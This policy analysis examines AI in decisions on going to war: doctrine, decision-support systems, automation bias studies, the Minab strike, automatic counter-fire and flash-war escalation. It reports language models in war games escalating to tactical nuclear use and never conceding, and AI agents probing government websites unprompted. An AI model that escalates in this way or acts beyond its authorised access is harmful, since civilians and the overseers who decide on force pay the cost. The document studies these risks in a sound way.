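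An advance directive is a sensible way to authorise a ship's missile defence, but it suits political decisions less well, such as when to retaliate for a cyber attack. A patient's directive mainly affects the patient, and doctors and relatives can interpret it when it is needed, whereas a government's directive would affect a foreign state that had not agreed to it and might take effect before anyone could interpret it. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. NATO allies that approved such a directive by consensus would also give up the chance to object when it took effect.

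Neither NATO's principles nor the four states' texts contain a rule specifically on using AI in the decision to start a war. The table compares them on the same four questions as before.

| Text | Does it cover starting a war? | Who must keep control? | Whom does it bind? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: ethics opinion (2021) | No; it covers weapons | Military command | Nobody; it advises the minister | Software that only advises |
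| United Kingdom: AI policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Not expressly, though JSP 936 covers all defence AI | Humans, as the context requires | The defence ministry and armed forces | Intelligence bodies outside the ministry |
| Russia: concept for AI weapons (2022), as its diplomats present it | No; it covers weapons | An operator or a "higher-level control system" | The armed forces | Any fixed form of human control |
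| Israel: army statements (2024) | No; they cover targets | Analysts and officers | Nobody directly; they describe internal directives | Forecasts of whether an operation will lead to war |
| NATO: principles of responsible use (2021) | Not expressly, though they cover AI in general | Humans, of no stated rank | Members, politically but not legally | Who decides, and how much judgment is enough |

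## AI advice to leaders deciding on war

Most military AI doctrine covers weapons. Britain's JSP 936 and NATO's principles also apply to software that only advises, but neither explains how a leader should use such software when deciding whether to go to war. A leader who formally makes the decision can still lose much of the control over it if software has shaped the choice.

No government is known to use AI to advise leaders on whether to go to war. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) write that they know of no decision support system that advises on resort to force, except indirectly through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Most of the evidence on such advice therefore comes from experiments, war games and the use of AI in targeting.

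### From the sensor to the leader

Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers at the Australian National University, describe an imaginary system that would warn a leader of threats and suggest military options. It has three sets of models. The first, trained on examples that people have labelled, monitors a network of sensors for departures from peacetime activity, such as missile launches or heavier traffic on strategic routes. The second searches intelligence, news reports, policy briefs and transcripts for anything unusual, without labelled examples. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to the third set of models. The third set combines the analysis with data on geography, military resources and enemy movements and suggests ways of using force.

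American forces already use AI to advise on how to fight a war. In the Iran campaign, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The account comes from a Pentagon official speaking at a conference held by Palantir, Maven's maker, so it probably describes the system at its best.

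A head of government would rarely see an AI system's output directly. An analyst would turn it into a paragraph, a committee would merge that paragraph with others, and an adviser would brief the leader. Each of them has reasons to shorten the text, and the caveats are usually the easiest part to cut. For example, the system might estimate a 60 percent chance of an attack, with a caveat that its data include no comparable mobilisation. The leader may be told only that an attack is likely.

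People can stop judging independently well before that briefing. An analyst with thousands of reports to read will mostly look at the ones the software flags. A planner who receives a ranked list of options will probably work on the top few, and "do nothing" may not be among them. Assaad and Williams assume that the leader also gets separate guidance from human advisers. But if the intelligence chief and the defence minister have both read the same threat analysis, their agreement adds little to that analysis.

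In the imagined design, one error can also distort both the threat assessment and the military plans. If the threat analysis wrongly reports that a neighbour is preparing to attack, the third set of models will suggest responses to an attack. The leader then receives plans that appear to confirm the assessment, although both come from the same mistake.

The advice a leader gets from an AI system depends heavily on the people who build the system and connect it to the government's procedures, few of whom attend cabinet meetings. Assaad and Williams point out that people shape a model when they select its data, design its training and decide how to present its output. They often have to sort cases into fixed categories even when the right category is open to dispute. Russia, for example, massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them, and invaded the following February.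 Someone training a warning system would have to decide whether to label the first build-up as an exercise or as preparation for war. The system would apply that political judgment to later crises, and its output would not show the leader that anyone had made it.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack at regular intervals, and an attack is under way during 1 in every 10,000 checks. The system detects 99 percent of attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 percent, although many people would assume that an alarm from such an accurate system makes an attack almost certain.

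For example, if an attack is under way in 100 out of a million periods, the system detects it in 99 of those and raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. The table applies this ratio to different starting points, or priors.

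| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The system is equally accurate in every row. An alarm that leaves one leader fairly calm could therefore convince another, who already thought an attack quite likely, that war has come. Both would be reasoning correctly from their own priors. The prior is a judgment about the other government, and wars are too rare for anyone to calculate it reliably. If each period is a day, a prior of 1 in 10,000 means an attack about every 27 years, which is far too often for most pairs of neighbours and perhaps too rarely for a few.

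A government might ask another program to estimate the prior. If that program used the same sensors as the alarm, its estimate would already include part of the evidence, and multiplying by 990 would count that part twice.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the system detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would still be only 9 percent. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their previous rate would raise that chance to about 50 percent. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the system will then miss more real attacks. The government should not leave the choice of threshold to a contractor, because it involves weighing the risk of starting a war over a false alarm against the risk of missing a real attack.

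A second alarm from an independent system would raise the chance of a real attack from 9 percent to about 99 percent. But if both systems use the same satellite or were trained on the same data, they may make the same mistake, and the second alarm may add almost no evidence. A leader needs to know whether the systems are independent, and a short briefing could easily leave that out.

A 9 percent chance of attack is still about 900 times higher than before the alarm. It would justify putting forces on alert, checking other sources and calling the other government. It would be a poor reason to strike first, because in about ten out of eleven such cases the other side would not have been attacking. The same calculation applies to nuclear warnings, but there is far less time to check them.

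The example also assumes error rates that a radar might achieve when detecting missiles in flight, but there is no public evidence that any program can forecast a government's intentions nearly as well.

### Whether people would overrule the machine

Automation bias can lead people either to act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Experiments on soldiers are scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

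The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample had attended university and was 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

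In the easier rounds, where participants could check each feature against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing.

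The study also measured the opposite error, failing to follow correct advice, at 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, this apparently included people whose first answer was already correct.

Rejecting correct information from a machine can be as deadly as trusting its errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

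The West Point results suggest that training may help, but the study can't prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The public took the test three years earlier, before many people had used an AI chatbot, and did much worse than the cadets in the practice rounds. Cadets also have less experience than the officers who would advise a government. The study did not measure errors of omission.

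There are stronger reasons not to apply the results to a head of government. A cadet can compare a wing with a picture, but a president has nothing comparable for checking a forecast of another leader's intentions. The cadets also committed to an answer before they received any advice. A leader usually hears the assessment before forming an opinion, so the experiment may understate the problem.

More reliable software could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Staff would find it very hard to doubt a system that had correctly reported no attack every day for ten years, and they would have had little practice in doing so.

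### The school in Minab

The Iran war provides evidence of over-reliance on AI in practice, though in targeting rather than in the decision to go to war. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March and had not published its report by late September. Officials involved in the inquiry described it anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

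These officials said that small failures had added up. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise the target list. The officials also blamed gaps in the intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI.

The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

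Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, Maven's supplier, responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true, in which case staff were relying on a safeguard that Palantir did not think it had provided.

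Much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes with Maven, but could take staff hours in earlier conflicts. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. Palantir has since given Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a source says the tools have already found some anomalies. The officers' expectation of Maven was therefore not absurd, but they had apparently not confirmed that Maven could meet it.

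Other reporting puts more of the blame on people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former officials and others said people were at fault. Semafor noted that anyone who checked the target against old records would have found little reason to question it. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior officers had ignored warnings about the age of the intelligence. If so, at least some people in the chain knew of the danger, and deference to software cannot be the whole explanation.

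The AI's role is also unclear. American forces reportedly used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, but The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack.

The strike came after the decision to go to war, so it is not evidence about how that decision was made. But what the officials describe resembles an error of omission, which could also occur in warning intelligence. Analysts who expect software to flag any important change may take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing has changed. If a database still labelled a neighbour's barracks as empty, or a civilian rocket site as a missile base, the mistake could carry through the assessment and into the options given to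 the leader, because everyone involved might assume that someone else, or the software, had checked.

### Estimating whether a war would succeed

Leaders considering war usually ask their generals what force could achieve. In a 2022 study based on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, the Danish researcher Søren Sjøgren concluded that they made key planning decisions through professional judgment, discretion and intuition. Under the US Army's 2023 handbook on military decision-making, a commander may tell the staff to develop only one course of action when time is extremely short. The handbook acknowledges that this choice is often intuitive.

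AI could help leaders deciding on war in fairly ordinary ways. A program could use data on terrain, weather, supplies and the state of the country's own forces to compare many more plans than a tired staff can. It could also draw diagrams that help ministers understand a plan. Wearable devices could warn senior officials that they are too exhausted to think clearly. Exhaustion is a problem in war cabinets; the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reporters described President Bush's advisers as puffy-eyed from lack of sleep.

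When a program narrows 20 plans to three, it eliminates 17 that the commander may never review. It would be safer to use software to add options or to test the ones the staff already prefer. Software also has better data on the country's own forces than on how an enemy will respond, and decisions on war often go wrong because leaders misjudge the enemy's response.

Good intuition comes from repeated practice with clear feedback. A general may have planned dozens of operations but advised on starting only one or two wars, so a leader has less reason to rely on the general's intuition about whether to start one. Machine learning models also have few such decisions to learn from.

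Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, makes a broader objection in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026). He considers two principles from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought on when and how to fight. The first is that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. The second discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war. Both seem well suited to software because applying them requires estimating a probability.

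Renic argues that the first principle has no fixed meaning for software to measure. For Ukraine, for example, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The probability of success differs greatly between these aims, and choosing among them is a political decision. He adds that morale, will and luck, none of which is easy to quantify, help determine who wins.

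Two American wars illustrate Renic's concern. In Vietnam, officials relied on enemy body counts and other statistics, many of them inaccurate, and underestimated North Vietnam's determination. Renic thinks a capable program would surely have predicted a quick military victory before the 2011 intervention in Libya. That prediction would have been correct but would have missed the country's political collapse afterwards.

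The Libyan example shows the danger of asking a narrow question more than it shows a defect in software. Officials could have asked a program or a historian what would happen in the five years after Gaddafi fell. Renic makes the good counterpoint that a precise number attracts attention, so officials may stop asking about whatever it leaves out. The Vietnam War supports his point, since officials then did much the same with far simpler tools.

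In decisions on limited strikes, Renic worries about "action bias", an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. He compares it to football goalkeepers' tendency to dive for penalties even when they would do better to stand still. He fears that software which constantly presents options will accustom leaders to choosing one. As an example of people acting as a "rubber stamp", he cites the reported 20-second check of Lavender's targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, which weakens the example.

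### Language models in war games

Officials could also ask a language model directly what to do in a crisis. Two studies from 2024 made researchers wary of this. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models by having each one play all eight fictional countries in a simulation. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. This may be the research that Rong and Hu cited in *PLA Daily*. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

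The models in both studies are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, repeated the exercise with three much more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though companies have since released newer ones. He had them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

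On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

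Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

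GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won 75 percent of them, whereas without one it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because each deadline was part of a particular story. Even so, testing an AI adviser only in open-ended crises could mislead officials. They would have found GPT-5.2 cautious, possibly too cautious, when it might have given very different advice in a crisis with an ultimatum.

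These games cannot show how real leaders would behave. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and there were no human players, so the games could not test whether a person would accept a model's advice. Every scenario was already a crisis between nuclear powers, and a model could win by escalating, without any of the human consequences. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness was part of the role. 21 games are also too few for precise estimates of how often a model would use nuclear weapons.

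The most relevant result of the games for a war cabinet is probably that the models never chose a concession. A model that never concedes when it plays a leader may also rank concessions low when it drafts options for one, and the leader might not notice that they were missing. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions.

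### Could AI restrain a leader?

Renic fairly sets out a serious case for letting AI advise on war, then rejects most of it. Leaders have often overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated the losses. Fear, revenge and frustration have driven them into reckless wars, and their advisers have often gone along. Experts can also be too pessimistic. In February 2022, many in both Russia and the West expected Ukraine to be overwhelmed quickly, and a Ukrainian leader who believed them might have surrendered. An AI program has no grievances, does not get angry and feels no pressure to agree with other advisers.

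A leader could also use software to hear objections that nobody around him dares to raise, since an official who tells an autocrat that his invasion will fail risks his job or worse, and a program has no job to lose. The software could set out the strongest case against a war, list similar wars that went badly, or explain how the other side might see a troop movement. Wheeler and Holmes hope that AI could also help leaders recognise an opponent's fear.

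The case for AI advice is strongest when leaders want to hear objections. Leaders who don't want them can choose another program, change the question or ignore the answer, much as leaders have long done with human advisers. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who has already decided on war may get a well-written argument for it instead of objections.

Payne's games also suggest that software, though it has no wishes, can make the errors that wishful thinking produces in people. GPT-5.2 consistently predicted more restraint from its opponents than they showed. In one game, Gemini flagged the possibility that an opponent's repeated empty threats were masking preparations for a real nuclear strike, but it still predicted only another threat. The opponent launched the strike that turn. Claude's predictions, however, showed almost no overall bias, so the problem may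 depend on the model and could perhaps be reduced.

AI could slow a rush to war if it saved staff time and leaders spent that time thinking. At Minab, officers had software that cut hours of work to minutes, but their superiors wanted more than 1,000 targets hit in a day. Much of the time saved evidently went into speeding up the campaign. Governments in a crisis will face similar pressure, so this benefit will probably depend on rules that protect time to deliberate. Renic recommends keeping "slack" in the process so that people can weigh legal, moral and political questions.

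The West Point experiment suggests an inexpensive rule requiring ministers and senior analysts to write down their own estimate of the threat before they see the AI's, as the cadets did with the aircraft. They would then have to explain any change of mind, and there would be a record of their independent judgment. A government could also require every set of options to include a concession and a decision not to fight, and give a few analysts the original intelligence without the AI's summary.

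Renic also wants governments to test where in the process people lose the ability or inclination to question and override a system. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed this problem with autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Renic wants governments to study it explicitly in decisions on whether to resort to force, including which ways of presenting a machine's advice leave people most able to reject it.

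## Fighting that starts through delegated or automatic responses

A cabinet that votes for war after reading an AI forecast knows it is making a decision, but fighting can also begin without such a decision. Ministers may approve the conditions for opening fire years before a radar track or a burst of network traffic meets them.

### From standing orders to an exchange of fire

The process usually starts when a government approves rules of engagement that allow its forces to defend themselves. It may add other rules for a particular mission. Commanders turn the rules into settings, such as a system's operating mode, the area it covers and the kinds of contact it treats as hostile. When a sensor reading matches the settings, the system fires. The other side sees an attack, and its own rules allow it to fire back. The two countries are now fighting, although neither government has decided to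 go to war and everyone involved may have stayed within their authority.

People can also lose track of what they have authorised. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes an example from Iraq in 2003. A unit operating Patriot, an American air defence missile system, had its software in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. When a track appeared that looked like an incoming missile, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, apparently as a precaution. Because the software was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused the system to fire. The track was false, and the interceptors killed an American Navy pilot.

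### Ships and bases

A sea-skimming missile comes over a ship's radar horizon perhaps 28 kilometres away. At one kilometre a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in less than half a minute. That is too little time for the captain to call the defence ministry, so navies gave their ships' defences automatic modes decades ago.

On American ships with the Aegis combat system, automated responses are authorised in stages. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe a review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors that prepares "packages" of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour before each deployment. The captain can then activate a package under rules of engagement that the political leadership has already approved. Once a package is active, the crew can still switch it off, but will do so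 only if they suspect a mistake.

Feldman and colleagues expect automation bias to weaken human supervision, and they recommend treating any partial handover of control as a total one. They say that trust in the Patriot air defense system contributed to its attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq.

Shooting down a missile is unlikely to start a war by itself, since nobody is aboard. The danger is greater if the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, or if commanders extend the automatic mode from interception to counter-fire, meaning shots at the ship or battery that launched the attack. Counter-fire kills people on the other side, and a supervised defensive system may not have gone through senior review under Directive 3000.09.

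Crews also make such mistakes without any automatic mode. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose pilot and weapons officer ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. According to Marine Corps Times (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had been failing for weeks, and that the data link between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Task & Purpose adds that the sailors on watch were inadequately trained.

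An automatic mode might have made the same mistake, because it would have used the same faulty data. The investigation's findings are more worrying for plans that rely on a person to intervene. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

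### Uncrewed patrols in disputed areas

A government that sends an armed drone boat to a disputed reef approves the patrol and its rules before the boat leaves port. An officer sets the area, the time limit and the conditions for firing. An operator ashore can stop the boat as long as the radio link works. If the link fails, the boat can act only on the instructions already on board.

Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, wrote CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the fullest study of how such patrols could draw China and the United States into a fight. He expects each side to disrupt the other's communications in a war, so both will want vehicles that can operate without them. He concedes that few major wars have begun with an accidental clash, but he thinks the risk between these two countries is rising. Each would probably blame the other for an incident,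 because China claims much of the area, which the United States considers open to everyone. When he wrote, the two militaries were barely using the communication links that might clear up a misunderstanding. Both also have reason to strike first, since a surprise salvo can make the smaller navy the larger one within minutes.

The rules that keep crewed ships and aircraft apart don't work well for uncrewed ones. Some require lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot carry, and others apply only to crewed vessels and aircraft, as Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* explains. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then collided with it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that the fighter's conduct would have breached the American-Russian agreement on incidents at sea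 if the drone had been crewed.

Shugart proposes keeping armed uncrewed vehicles out of certain zones and creating a standard signal for a vehicle that its operators can no longer control. The signal could stop the other side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but only if the other side believes it. A government could also send the signal falsely to disguise a deliberate strike.

Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution tested his proposals in a tabletop game about a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the Americans would not be giving up much, because they would probably program their vehicles that way anyway. The players' conclusion is only expert opinion, but the calculations below on automatic replies give some support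 to adopting the rules without China.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia appears to have already used a drone designed to choose its own final target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station. As it approached, onboard software was supposed to pick the final target, probably propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from images.

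The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. Its computer, made by the American company Nvidia, costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so Ukrainian investigators could view the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of objects the drone would attack.

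According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software's choice of target therefore did not directly kill the three people. A person chose the petrol station, so Cole and Wilkinson overstate the case when they describe the drone as a weapon with no human involvement. Their description is accurate for the time after launch, when nobody could call the drone back.

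All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined wreckage. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting. Ukraine is developing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that the country had tested a fully autonomous system of its own in occupied Crimea, and that its quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

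The strike came in a war already under way, but the same hardware would work on a patrol along a tense border. If a government sent up drones without antennas and its leaders changed their minds ten minutes later, they could not call them off. A small state or an armed group could also afford the parts.

### Programs that strike back

Defensive programs on computer networks often respond within milliseconds. The risk of conflict comes from letting a program break into the attacker's computers and disable them, as well as block the attack. A minister could approve such responses once, for a whole category of attacks, and the program might use that authority years later. A technician could switch the program off, but probably only after it had acted.

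Feldman and colleagues say interest in this kind of "active defence" is growing, partly because governments' procedures for answering physical attacks are too slow for cyberspace. They cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed in 1981 that tit for tat, copying the other side's last move, does well in repeated games. But it works only if each player can see what the other did. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a harmless move for a hostile one, they can go on punishing each other indefinitely.

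Automatic retaliation in cyberspace is likely to hit the wrong party, since attackers routinely work through other people's computers. Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He worried that an attacker in one country could make an attack appear to come from another, and that the program would then hit a hospital there. The agency did not confirm his account, and no government is publicly known to run such a program against other states.

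AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, have already probed government websites without anyone ordering them to. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer. "Probed" could mean anything from scanning a site to trying to break in. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models.

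The agents belonged to an American company and were not part of a military operation, and the American government did not treat the probing as an act of war. If a similar agent had probed a Chinese or Russian ministry, the ministry would have seen an intrusion from American addresses, and a program that struck back automatically could not have determined that no American official was responsible.

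### Thirty moves in five minutes

Suppose two armed systems patrol opposite sides of a disputed line, and a stray shot triggers them. Each responds ten seconds after the other's last move. Officers on both sides ask their headquarters what to do, and the review takes five minutes, about as long as the Navy's watch captain went without ordering anyone to cease fire. The systems therefore make 30 moves, 15 each, before a person can intervene.

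How far the fighting escalates depends on the size of each reply. Suppose both governments design their systems to match the force of each attack, but each system overestimates that force by 20 percent. Every reply is then 1.2 times as heavy as the attack before it, and the 30th reply is 1.2^30, or about 237, times as heavy as the first attack.

The result is very sensitive to that ratio. If the engineers set each system to reply with 20 percent less than its estimate of the incoming fire, the ratio would be 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and the thirtieth reply would be less than a third as heavy as the stray shot.

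No ship carries enough missiles for the 237-fold case, so real vessels would run out long before the review ended. A cyber program does not use ammunition, so it does not have this limit. The table shows the case with the 1.2 ratio under several limits.

| Limit | Moves in five minutes | Size of the last reply (stray shot = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 237 |
| Both systems wait 60 seconds before each reply | 5 | 2.5 |
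| Only one system waits 60 seconds | 8 or 9 | 4 to 5 |
| Each system may reply three times, then needs a person's approval | 6 | 3 |
| Only one system has that limit | 6 or 7 | 3 to 4 |
| Both may fire only inside a fixed area | 30 | 237, but only at targets in the area |

A pause slows the exchange, while a limit on the number of replies ends it after about a minute and leaves the officers four minutes in which nothing is firing. Both work quite well even if only one side adopts them, provided the other side's system only ever answers fire. An enemy attacking deliberately would carry on, and would do more damage if he knew that the fourth shot would go unanswered. For that reason, a government could reasonably accept a limit on counter-fire but refuse one on shooting down incoming missiles.

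A geographic limit keeps the fighting away from ports, airfields and cities, though it does not change the number of moves. Leaders who finish the review then have to respond to some lost patrol boats instead of a bombed naval base. The limit also keeps a vehicle that strays off course from opening fire where nobody expects it. Such a limit is much weaker for a cyber program, because an attack can cross several countries' networks and its source may not be where it appears to be.

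### The "flash war" argument

Scharre has made the best-known case that such exchanges could start or widen a war. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compared them to "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms react to one another and make prices plunge within minutes. A crash in 2010 wiped out about $1 trillion in market value, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre warned that battlefields have nothing similar, and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a crash.

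He has since repeated the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to a summary under the name of the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, he considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital.

The comparison with markets is useful but limited. An exchange can halt trading for everyone because it runs the market, but no equivalent authority can halt military operations in the South China Sea. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades after the 2010 crash, but governments cannot undo the sinking of a ship. War is safer in other respects, since missiles take minutes to arrive and traders' orders take a fraction of a second. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, where speeds are closest to those of a market. Rival governments also do not need a joint authority to install a circuit breaker, because each can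 limit its own systems.

Experimental evidence is limited. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a war game in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. They describe the report, now several years old, as exploratory, and the outcome of any such game depends on what its designers allow machines to do. The game shows how escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

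Players in the RAND game also chose different autonomy settings to signal resolve, using the loss of human control as a threat. Rong and Hu similarly suggest that an enemy would fear a system that responds instantly. But the threat works only if the enemy knows about the setting. Autonomy is mostly a matter of software, and CNAS points out that an autonomous weapon can look essentially the same as a remotely piloted one. A government that secretly switched its drones to automatic would risk escalation without gaining any deterrence.

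CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 in which researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and players still tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This is evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's AI makes leaders reckless. It is less informative about a flash war, because the simulations tested how people react to uncertainty about AI, and a flash war would happen before people could react.

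### Why an incident need not become a war

Sceptics can reply that delegation has always carried this risk. Presidents have given officers advance authority even over nuclear weapons, and nervous soldiers have often started shooting. In July 1937 Japanese and Chinese troops exchanged fire near Beijing after a Japanese soldier briefly went missing, and within weeks the two countries were at full-scale war. In March 2026 three American F-15s went down over Kuwait. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Newsbomb, a Greek news site, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three by mistake. If that is right, a pilot who could see out of the cockpit made a worse error than the Gettysburg's crew.

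A well-tested automatic system may well make fewer errors than a tired crew, but its errors can spread further. A fault in shared software affects every vessel that runs it, possibly on the same night, whereas a nervous captain affects only one ship. The other government would then see what looked like a coordinated attack and have good reason to doubt that it was an accident. People also sometimes hesitate when something seems odd, which can stop an exchange of fire before it grows.

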